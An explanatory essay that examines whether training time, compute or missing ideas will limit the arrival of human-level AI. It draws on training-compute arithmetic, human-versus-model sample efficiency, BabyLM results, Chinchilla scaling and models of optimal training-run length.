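# Training Time, Compute and Ideas as Limits on Human-Level AI

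## What it means for training time to be the limit

Human-level AI can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. Most forecasters think its arrival is limited by computing power or by research ideas that nobody has had yet. A smaller group argues that the limit is training time, because a capable mind needs a long period of learning that neither more chips nor better algorithms can shorten. "Training time" has several meanings in this argument, and the claim is much more plausible on some of them than on others.

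### How developers train a model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the model produces an output, the training program measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In ordinary training, a step cannot begin until the previous one has finished.

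The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it based on a score. The score may come from human raters or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

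Outsiders have only a rough idea of how developers divide their effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post by David Hugh-Jones on the blog Wyclif's Dust, put reinforcement learning at 1% of training or less. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, though he was going by what people wrote on Twitter. The split affects how long training takes, because pretraining uses text that already exists and can go as fast as the chips allow, whereas reinforcement learning has to wait for each attempt to finish.

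Better methods and data also let developers reach the same performance with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the "training time" needed to match the prediction error of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. "Training time" here is a stand-in for compute, and the two are easily confused.

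### Three accounts of the limit

The case for compute as the limit starts with past progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview by a research group that tracks the field, attributes most AI progress to scale, because more compute, power and data have consistently given better performance. The strongest version of this view holds that scale will also fix the weaknesses critics think it cannot. Patel's 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the bet he thinks the leading labs are making. Models may need a million times more data than people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The finished model's ability to learn within a session is what counts, and more training improves it. Researchers in language processing once had their own list of fundamental problems, which larger models overcame. If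 the bet is right, the date of human-level AI depends mostly on how quickly the world can build chips and data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Sutskever doubts it. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field now has more companies than ideas. He added that the most important ideas took little hardware to demonstrate. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a blunter case, listing six problems that scaling will not solve: hierarchical planning, continual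 learning (learning after deployment), learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, which goes too far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which would be hard to achieve with no gain in planning or reliability. But the view that ideas are the limit doesn't depend on that claim, since it requires only one missing idea that no affordable amount of compute can replace.

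Hugh-Jones bases the case for time on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up through practice and cannot write down. Reinforcement learning needs data specific to each task, and nobody knows how well tacit skill carries over from law to medicine, or even from town planning in Leeds to the same job in Bristol. People spend years specialising, and an AI cleverer than any person might have to do the same, so he expects slow progress through one domain after another.

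Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the fullest argument of this kind. It runs as follows:

1. Most skills come only through practice.
2. For most kinds of work, developers do not have the data that such practice requires. Plenty of text describes negotiation, but very little of it records the steps of a negotiation in a form a model could learn from.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no examples.
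4. Simulation does not help either, because the data depend on how customers, voters or rivals will react, and the simulator does not know that until they do.

Reed concludes that skill outside coding has to come from slow contact with the real world "in serial time". He is writing about whether superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, would quickly follow the automation of AI research. But the four steps would apply equally to any system that has to master work outside text and code.

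### When a constraint binds

Building a model takes chips, methods and time, so all three accounts have some basis. An input is a binding constraint if having more of it, with the others unchanged, would bring human-level AI noticeably sooner.

Training time is the limit when shortening it would bring human-level AI much sooner. Suppose we already have the ideas and the chips, but the system must spend eight years in a job where each lesson builds on the last. Halving that time saves four years. If instead a missing idea will take five years to find, and the training run that uses it will take ninety days, halving the run saves 45 days out of more than five years, so training time is hardly the limit.

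Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If an input's elasticity is near zero, that input is not limiting output. Several inputs can have sizeable elasticities at once, depending on how easily one can substitute for another. Suppose progress R depends on compute C and ideas I. If R = √(C × I), doubling either one raises progress by about 41%, so both limit progress. If R is the smaller of C and I, only the scarcer one limits progress, and more of the other adds nothing. If R = C + I, enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is one in the first case, zero in the second and infinite in the third.

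Estimates of σ for AI research are uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu asked whether researchers' labour can replace the compute that laboratories use for experiments. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ was near zero, which means that extra labour achieves little without extra compute. The result depended on the choice of model, and they had limited data on research compute and wages.

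"Compute" also covers several inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute used to train models, to run experiments, and to run AI systems as researchers. A shortage of any one of these could delay progress even if the others were ample.

The input that drove past progress isn't necessarily the one that limits further progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a simple economic model in which Moore's Law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, was the main driver of AI progress. In the same model, research labour has an elasticity of 0.8, so 10% more labour yields about 8% more output. Moore's Law could still have contributed more if computing power grew much faster than the research workforce. The limiting input may also change from one decade to the next. According to Sutskever, researchers in the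 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them, whereas now the computers are large and ideas are scarce.

### Exchanging chips for days

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the usual way to work it out from the hardware:

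training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

If 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. These values are realistic. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, and Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 of them in one cluster by July 2024. Erben and colleagues put typical use at 20% to 60% of capacity and the length of leading runs at two to four months. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

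Doubling the chips to 200,000 doubles the total compute, and so does running the original 100,000 for 180 days. A developer who wants 3 × 10^26 FLOP can therefore use 200,000 chips for 45 days or 50,000 chips for 180. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group works out training compute, uses the chip-day as a unit for this reason. One of its examples is an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days, which could in principle mean 2,500 chips for one day or one chip for nearly seven years.

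One can also estimate training compute without using time, as roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters would use the example's 3 × 10^26 FLOP on about 52 trillion tokens, however long the training took.

So training time is a separate limit from compute only where developers cannot make up for less time with more chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The longest training run* that a developer who rents hardware has reason to wait for prices to fall and then train briefly on many more chips. Adding chips can shorten training only so far, because some calculations have to happen in order and chips sit idle while they wait for each other. The formula still holds, but the extra chips lower the share of capacity in use, so the developer gets less than the doubling suggests.

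### Four things called training time

In the plainest sense, training time is the wall-clock length of one run, such as the 90 days above. That length depends as much on how many chips the developer bought as on how learning works.

People also use "training time" to mean the number of serial steps, which are updates that have to follow one another, or the amount of experience, which is how much data or interaction the learner has processed. The original transformer, for example, trained for 300,000 steps, each on a batch of 25,000 tokens, so it processed 7.5 billion tokens. With batches twice as large, it would have processed the same amount of text in 150,000 steps, though possibly with a worse result. The amount of experience alone is a poor guide to how long training takes, since many chips can process different parts of the data at once. Writers who compare AI with people sometimes count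 experience in subjective years. A simulated brain running at ten times human speed would go through thirty subjective years in three calendar years.

Finally, training can be limited by the time it takes to get data or results from the outside world. It may take years to find out whether a new business's plan was sound. Patel's essay contrasts this with coding, where a thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of the same problem. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it, and faster chips don't make the election happen sooner.

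The strong claim requires lessons that must be learned one after another. Long training runs alone are not enough, because more chips might shorten them, and neither is needing a lot of experience, because many copies can gather it in parallel. The shortest possible training time is the number of lessons that must be learned in sequence multiplied by the time each takes. If a political skill consists of three lessons, each of which takes a four-year election cycle and makes sense only after the one before, learning it takes twelve years however many copies are at work. If the lessons are independent, three copies can learn them in four years, provided that someone can then merge what they have learned.

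An exchange under *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers whether copies of a model can pool their experience. In its example, ten copies of a model with roughly the mind of an eight-year-old each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. The question is whether a developer could combine what they learned into one model that is no worse off than if it had done all ten activities in turn. If so, running more copies would provide more experience without taking more time. The post also considers the strong claim that training would be slow even on infinitely fast computers. For that to be true, the system would have to be able to learn only by spending tens of thousands of hours in the physical world, one after another, and copies would have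 to be unable to pool their experience. The post's author thinks this highly unlikely, and expects books, videos and virtual environments to supply most of what a system needs. He grants that some learning has to come in order, as multiplication comes before advanced algebra, but says he has no good sense of how much.

Reed's four steps, if they are right, show that AI needs contact with the real world, but not that the contact must come in sequence. His remedy is to deploy AI throughout the economy, which would let millions of copies learn at the same time. The limit would then be how fast businesses adopt AI and share their data, plus how long each result takes to come in. That could still take years, but it is a weaker claim than that a mind needs a long education that can't be shortened.

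### What counts as human-level

The answer also depends on what counts as human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hugh-Jones distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. His argument about time applies mainly to economic AGI, because a system could reason and learn as well as a person before it had learned any job.

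Forecasters often choose milestones that are easier to pin down. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than ordinary human competence. A coding system can often find out within minutes whether its program works, while one learning to run a company might wait a year for the accounts. So someone could consistently believe that training time hardly affects when the Automated Coder arrives but determines when AI can do everyone else's job.

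## Comparisons with how long people take to learn

People take about twenty years to become competent adults, and no school has shortened this to five. Several writers infer that a machine with human abilities would need an education of similar length, no matter how fast its chips are. This inference is older than the term "artificial intelligence". It mixes claims about how much a learner has to take in with claims about how quickly it can do so, and the evidence for the two is very different.

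### The argument that learning cannot be skipped

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how one might program a computer to pass as a person in written conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate could finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). To save time, he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain had so little mechanism that programming one would be easy. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

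That is an estimate of labour, and Turing did not estimate how long the schooling would last. He expected to teach one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another, so the process would take more than one childhood. He noted that computer parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety and did not suggest using it to shorten the lessons. Faster parts would do little to shorten them if the teacher talked at human speed.

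Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) depicts such an education. Ana, a former zookeeper, spends years raising Jax, a "digient", or software creature that learns by living in a virtual world. She tries to interest a robot company in digients, but one of its researchers objects that they take far too long to become useful. Ana thinks the company is hoping for something impossible. She reflects that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

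Ana's reasoning is unusually clear, though a novella is not evidence, and she makes two concessions that weaken it. She accepts that anyone can copy a finished digient without limit, so somebody has to spend the twenty years only once. She also tells the company that once there are enough digients to be companions for each other, they will no longer depend on people and could run at "hothouse speeds". The second concession is partly a sales pitch, and she is far from confident that running digients that fast would produce a genius. Her technical term, "incompressible", doesn't help her much. Data are incompressible when no shorter description can reproduce them, which sets a minimum on how much a learner must take in, but a computer can read an incompressible file as fast as any other file of the same size.

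Hugh-Jones's post on Wyclif's Dust moves the argument from childhood to working life, using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. He compares a chatbot told to act like a senior developer, which has never met a client, to a three-year-old in a wizard costume. He thinks neural networks can probably learn anything people can, but he worries that plumbers and actuaries learn from quite different kinds of material, so a system would have to learn each trade separately. He allows that some tacit knowledge gets into text. For example, someone who reads an internet forum for long enough picks up its culture, though nobody there explains it.

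Together these writers supply the premises of an argument that human-level AI must take decades to train:

1. Nobody can write adult competence into a machine directly, so the machine has to learn it.
2. Learning it takes at least as much experience as a person gets.
3. The experience has to come in sequence, at roughly the speed at which people live it.
4. Little of what a system learns in one field helps it in the next, so it has to start again each time.

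The history of AI supports the claim that competence has to be learned. Nobody hired the sixty programmers Turing thought might be able to program a machine by hand to pass his test, and today's leading systems all get their abilities from training. The other premises are less certain.

### How much people and models learn from

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) compares people and models on sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of a model's tokens to a person's words is 100,000 to one at 20 trillion tokens and a million to one at 200 trillion.

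So today's models need far more experience than people do, but they get through it quickly. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest training sets of openly released models at about 40 trillion tokens. A 90-day run on that much text processes 5 million tokens a second. At Patel's rate, a person would need 3.6 million years to get through the same text. Poor sample efficiency makes training expensive, but slows it only where the data arrive slowly.

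Driving is a better case for the argument about time, because the data come from real roads. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even counting the 16 years in which the teenager gained physical intuition, Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data. On road miles alone, that range fits Tesla but not Waymo. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system and that Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles on their own. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 3,600 times that and Waymo's is about 70 times, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

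Knoche also thinks the comparison is unfair because the network that steers has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while a human brain has some 150 trillion connections. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that size is irrelevant. He argued that if any general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have used it, since that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but he gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If he is right, a fleet of 1,000 cars could collect the data in a day.

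### Evolution and the senses

A common objection is that people do not start from nothing, because evolution served as their pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small for that. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He argues that evolution produced good settings for the learning process and good signals of what to learn, but that each person still has to acquire the detailed knowledge in one lifetime.

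Prior knowledge still makes a large difference. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform video game. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and rotated the picture 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways. When they masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A learning program that they tried on a smaller version was mostly unaffected, because it had never relied on those cues. So people learn new tasks quickly in good part because of what they already know. The experiment cannot separate what the players were born with from what they learned as children. This matters for the argument about time because, if they learned it as children, the teenager's 20 hours of driving build on years of earlier learning.

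Patel also replies that evolution cannot explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student tries a textbook problem once or twice. Turing identified one reason for this in 1950. A pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language too.

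Knoche points out that models can already learn from instructions in this way. A frontier model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and it can use new software correctly after reading the manual once. What it learns this way lasts only for the session, unless developers solve continual learning.

The senses are the other common objection. A child sees, hears and touches things all day, and Patel accepts that this might come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Knoche puts it higher. Each eye sends the brain signals along about a million nerve fibres, at roughly 10 bits a second each. He adds only 20% for the second eye, because the two see much the same scene, and counts 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12:

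10^6 fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10^8) seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

That is about 300 terabytes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits, or 20 terabytes. By this count, the child's training set is about 15 times as large.

However, people who are born blind grow up just as intelligent as everyone else. Patel makes this point, and Byrnes made it independently to Knoche, adding that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. Patel also notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Turing used Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, to argue that education needs only some form of two-way communication. A blind child still touches things, moves about and talks to people, so these cases do not show that a mind could learn from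 text alone. But they make it hard to believe that the volume of sensory data explains how little language people need. They also suggest that most people get more experience than they need to develop normal intelligence.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first round, estimates that large language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a child hears. The first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, so much of the usual data is unnecessary for some purposes.

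Language models trained on 10 million to 100 million words still fall short of people. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best of these models with related ones. The most common test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and counts how often it assigns the higher probability to the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. On rarer constructions, which linguists cite as evidence of inborn grammar, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training text from 10 million words to 50 million didn't help. Children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after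 hearing about 50 million words. They hear those words only once, while the models went over their text three to ten times.

Progress on this has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which models were allowed to see each word ten times on average. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, a version of the previous year's winner. The organisers also considered replacing the tests that require extra training with plain prompts containing no examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not develop a robust ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the competition's limit. Current designs therefore seem to need more language than any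 child hears before they can learn quickly within a session.

This evidence comes from small models trained on small budgets and tested on grammar and simple language tasks. It is good evidence that current methods use data inefficiently, but weaker evidence about training time. Charpentier and colleagues report that models in the 2024 round did better when they were trained on the same words more times, so longer training does help. They treated this as an advantage for teams with more computing power, and limited the number of passes over the data in 2025 partly for that reason.

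### Why a larger model does not close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections and frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one connection is equivalent to one parameter, perhaps models will learn as efficiently as people once they are twenty times larger.

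One can check this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in their paper on a model called Chinchilla. It gives a model's prediction error, or loss L, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D it trains on:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^0.34 is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^0.28 is the error from too little data, where A and B are constants. An infinitely large model would have no error from being too small, and the question is how much less data it would need.

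1. Training compute is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 0.34 × A/N^0.34 equals 0.28 × B/D^0.28. The error from size is then 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the error from data.
2. Count the error from data as 1. The two errors together make 1.82.
3. Make the model infinitely large, so that the error from size falls to zero. The error from data can now rise to 1.82 without changing the loss.
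4. That error is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

An infinitely large model would therefore need about 8.5 times less data for the same loss, which Patel rounds to 10. A model twenty times larger, about the size of a brain, would need 4.5 times less. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the fit, and their exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, lower the factor for an infinite model to about 7. Dividing a 40-trillion-token training set by 8.5 leaves 4.7 trillion tokens, still more than 20,000 childhoods' worth.

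The calculation assumes that the developer divided compute optimally between model size and data. Many developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run, and those models would gain more from being larger. If the error from size were twice the error from data, the factor would be 3^(1/0.28), or about 50, which is well above 8.5 but far below 100,000. A formula fitted to ordinary models may also fail at extremes, but an experiment with the same aim found a saving of similar size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well models can be trained on 200 million tokens, about one childhood by Patel's count, with unlimited compute. The researchers combined larger models, repeated passes over the text, stronger safeguards against memorising it, and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are pooled. Together,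 these methods matched the baseline with 5.17 times less data.

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That would mean AI needs a better way of learning, which favours the view that ideas are the limit. Knoche is less convinced that anything so fundamental is missing, and expects known techniques to close most of the gap with more compute. His best example is EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a video game and then plans and practises inside it. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them, but it did very badly on some that need long exploration.

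Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number matters no matter how few of them a cleverer version would need to play for real. The objection is fair when comparing brains with programs, but it matters less for training time, because imagined games run as fast as the chips allow and only the two hours of real play are limited by the speed of the game.

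### Learning one job at a time

Hugh-Jones expects AI to master one field after another because skills do not carry over between them. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, replies that he is describing today's algorithms. A trained network transfers badly, so one that has learned chess is no use at Go, but its training algorithm transfers very well. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both games. If AI researchers, human or artificial, found an algorithm as sample-efficient as a person, a system would need only as many examples of each job as a human trainee sees. Forethought thinks companies could collect those examples in a few months.

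This reply depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet. Forethought expects automated AI research to find it, but accepts that the AI systems doing the research will at first be worse than people at learning from little data. Until then, Hugh-Jones's description of the data problem remains accurate.

But his conclusion about pace doesn't follow from it. If he is right that learning law doesn't help a system with medicine, one copy can study law while another studies medicine. The same goes for town planning in Leeds and in Bristol. Fields have to be learned in sequence only when the earlier one helps with the later one, and he doubts that this transfer happens. His argument does suggest that training would be expensive, because somebody has to gather data in every field, and developers with limited money and staff may well choose to take the fields one at a time.

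### Thirty years of experience in 140 days

The most important premise is that experience has to come in sequence, at about the speed of human life. Byrnes examined it in his post *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, which responds to one estimate in a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks and that researchers will eventually discover it, then asks how long training would take.

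A central estimate of the computing needed to match a brain is 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. So a whole upbringing comes to

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that pace, training with 10^24 FLOP takes 140 days, and the system gets about 80 seconds of experience in every second of real time.

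Hardware has since improved. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% of capacity, would need about seven hours. Cotra multiplied the total number of operations by 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, which would raise the time on the same cluster to about 290 days. Byrnes thinks this allowance is a mistake because a program that ran the brain's algorithm directly should need fewer operations than a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it can simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator.

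These figures assume that the work can be divided among many chips, and this assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. Byrnes cites a 2015 comparison based on how fast computers pass messages between their parts. By that measure, the best supercomputers of the time could not quite simulate a brain at normal speed, and training might take decades. He argues that the measure is too pessimistic because most connections in a brain are short, so most messages would stay within one chip. He puts the traffic between chips at about a thousandth of the comparison's figure. He also argues more generally that the brain gets its results from slow parts working at the same time, so its algorithm must be easy to divide. Chips are about ten million times faster than neurons. If engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work, they would still get a hundredfold speed-up, and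 thirty years of learning would take about 110 days.

Byrnes says he is no expert on parallel computing and calls some of his figures shaky. He expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, with all other experiments done on a small scale, whereas Turing expected to raise one child machine after another. Byrnes concludes only that there is more than a one in four chance that waiting for training runs would delay transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by less than five years.

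### Whether copies can pool what they learn

One can save time either by speeding up one learner or by running many copies and combining what they learn. The comments under Byrnes's post contain a long dispute about whether the second approach would work. Byrnes asks whether ten copies that spend an hour on ten different activities could combine what they learn, and he sets out three answers. A machine-learning engineer would say of course they could, since the field has always done this. A biologist would say that brains never evolved to do it and there is no reason to think it possible. Byrnes's own view is in between.

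A commenter replied that the biologist was assuming the conclusion. Animals cannot split into copies and merge again, so evolution never had a chance to use that ability. Its absence in animals is therefore not evidence about whether their learning algorithm would allow it. The commenter also argued that many experiences together are a better guide to how a learner should change than any single experience, which is noisy. For example, someone about to enter a maze full of deadly traps would want to watch as many other people as possible go first. Byrnes agreed that pooling experiences would help, but said he had no idea whether it would cut thirty years of experience to fifteen, five or two.

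Ordinary training already pools experience on a modest scale. Charpentier and colleagues trained one of their baseline models on 100 million words using 12,330 parameter updates, each based on 131,072 tokens. A child who hears 2,000 words an hour would need about four days to hear that much. There is also some evidence that the order of the material matters less for a model than for a human student. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have often tried putting simple text before difficult text. Bazin and colleagues find that ordering the data by hand brings no consistent gain, though letting the model's own progress determine the order does help.

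These results come from today's data-hungry methods, and a system that learned from as little data as a person does might work differently. The brain appears to learn from one experience at a time, and nobody knows how it learns so well that way. People also notice what they don't understand and seek it out, so what they learn next depends on what they have just learned. If learning from so little data depends on this sequence, an algorithm that could do it might be harder to split among many copies learning in parallel. Even then, on Byrnes's estimates, a single fast learner could finish within months if it learned from books, video or simulation.

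Training is slow in only one of Byrnes's cases, where the system can learn only by controlling a real robot and copies cannot share what they learn. Practicing day and night, such a system would take a little over two years to complete 20,000 hours and about ten years to complete 90,000. Byrnes thinks this case is unlikely because people who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he expects a system trained on virtual worlds and video to adapt quickly to a body. The analogy is rather optimistic, since a simulation leaves out a great deal that a real room contains.

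Human childhood is long partly because a person has one body and a brain that runs at one speed, and can pass on knowledge only by slow teaching. About twenty years of ordinary life, with perhaps 200 million words in it, is enough experience for this kind of learner, but that is no reason to think that a learner that runs faster, or in many copies, would need as long. It would need comparable time only where its lessons build on one another and depend on events that nobody can hurry, and we can't tell from a comparison with people how much of adult competence depends on such lessons.

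## Mathematical models of run length and retraining

Chips get cheaper and training methods get better every year, so a developer who spent ten years training one model might end up with a weaker one than a rival who waited. Researchers have turned this trade-off into a short equation that gives an upper limit on how long a training run should last, without assuming anything about how minds learn. A related mathematical model estimates how much the need to retrain would slow down AI systems that had taken over AI research.

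### Waiting for a faster computer

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) used the same reasoning to work out when to buy a computer for a very large calculation. "Slacking" meant taking time off until computers improved. The paper assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the buyer purchases one machine and keeps it until the calculation is done.

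A job that needs 41.2 months on today's machine would take 26 months on a machine bought a year from now, which would be 1.59 times as fast. Including the year of waiting, the job would be done in 38 months, about three months sooner than if it had started at once. Waiting saves time only for jobs that need more than 26 months on today's machine. For those jobs, the best plan is to wait until a new machine could do the work in 26 months and then start.

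The 26 months is 18/ln 2, the time in which computing power at a fixed price grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A bigger job requires a longer wait for faster hardware, but the calculation still takes 26 months once it starts. On these assumptions, a job that needs 100 years on today's machine would be finished in about ten and a half years, including little more than two years of running time. A training run that would take far too long on present hardware may therefore become practical later, provided that faster hardware speeds up the whole job.

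### The best length for a training run

Sevilla and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. In their simplest case, a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much training compute as possible by a deadline T. The developer picks a start date S, buys the best chips on sale that day and runs them until T. If H(S) is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, then

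compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

H(S) grows at a steady rate g. To find the best start date, consider a short delay of d years:

1. The delay improves the chips by a fraction g × d.
2. It also removes d from a run of length T − S, which is a fraction d/(T − S) of the running time.
3. Waiting pays for as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They are equal when g = 1/(T − S).

The best run length, L, is therefore 1/g whatever the deadline, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, so g is ln 2/2.46, or about 0.28, and the best run lasts about 3.6 years.

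If the deadline is eight years away and one unit is the compute that today's chips deliver in a year, starting today yields 8 units. Starting with one year left yields 7.1, because the chips are about seven times as good by then but run for only a year. Starting with 3.6 years left yields 12.4.

Budgets grow and algorithms improve while chips get better. The compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed 1.03 of that to rising budgets. They took the rate of algorithmic progress from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of (ln 44)/7, or 0.54 a year. If the developer has to commit to chips, budget and methods at the start of a run, the rates for all three add up.

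| What improves while the developer waits | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Combined rate g | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | No | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budgets | Yes | No single rate | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
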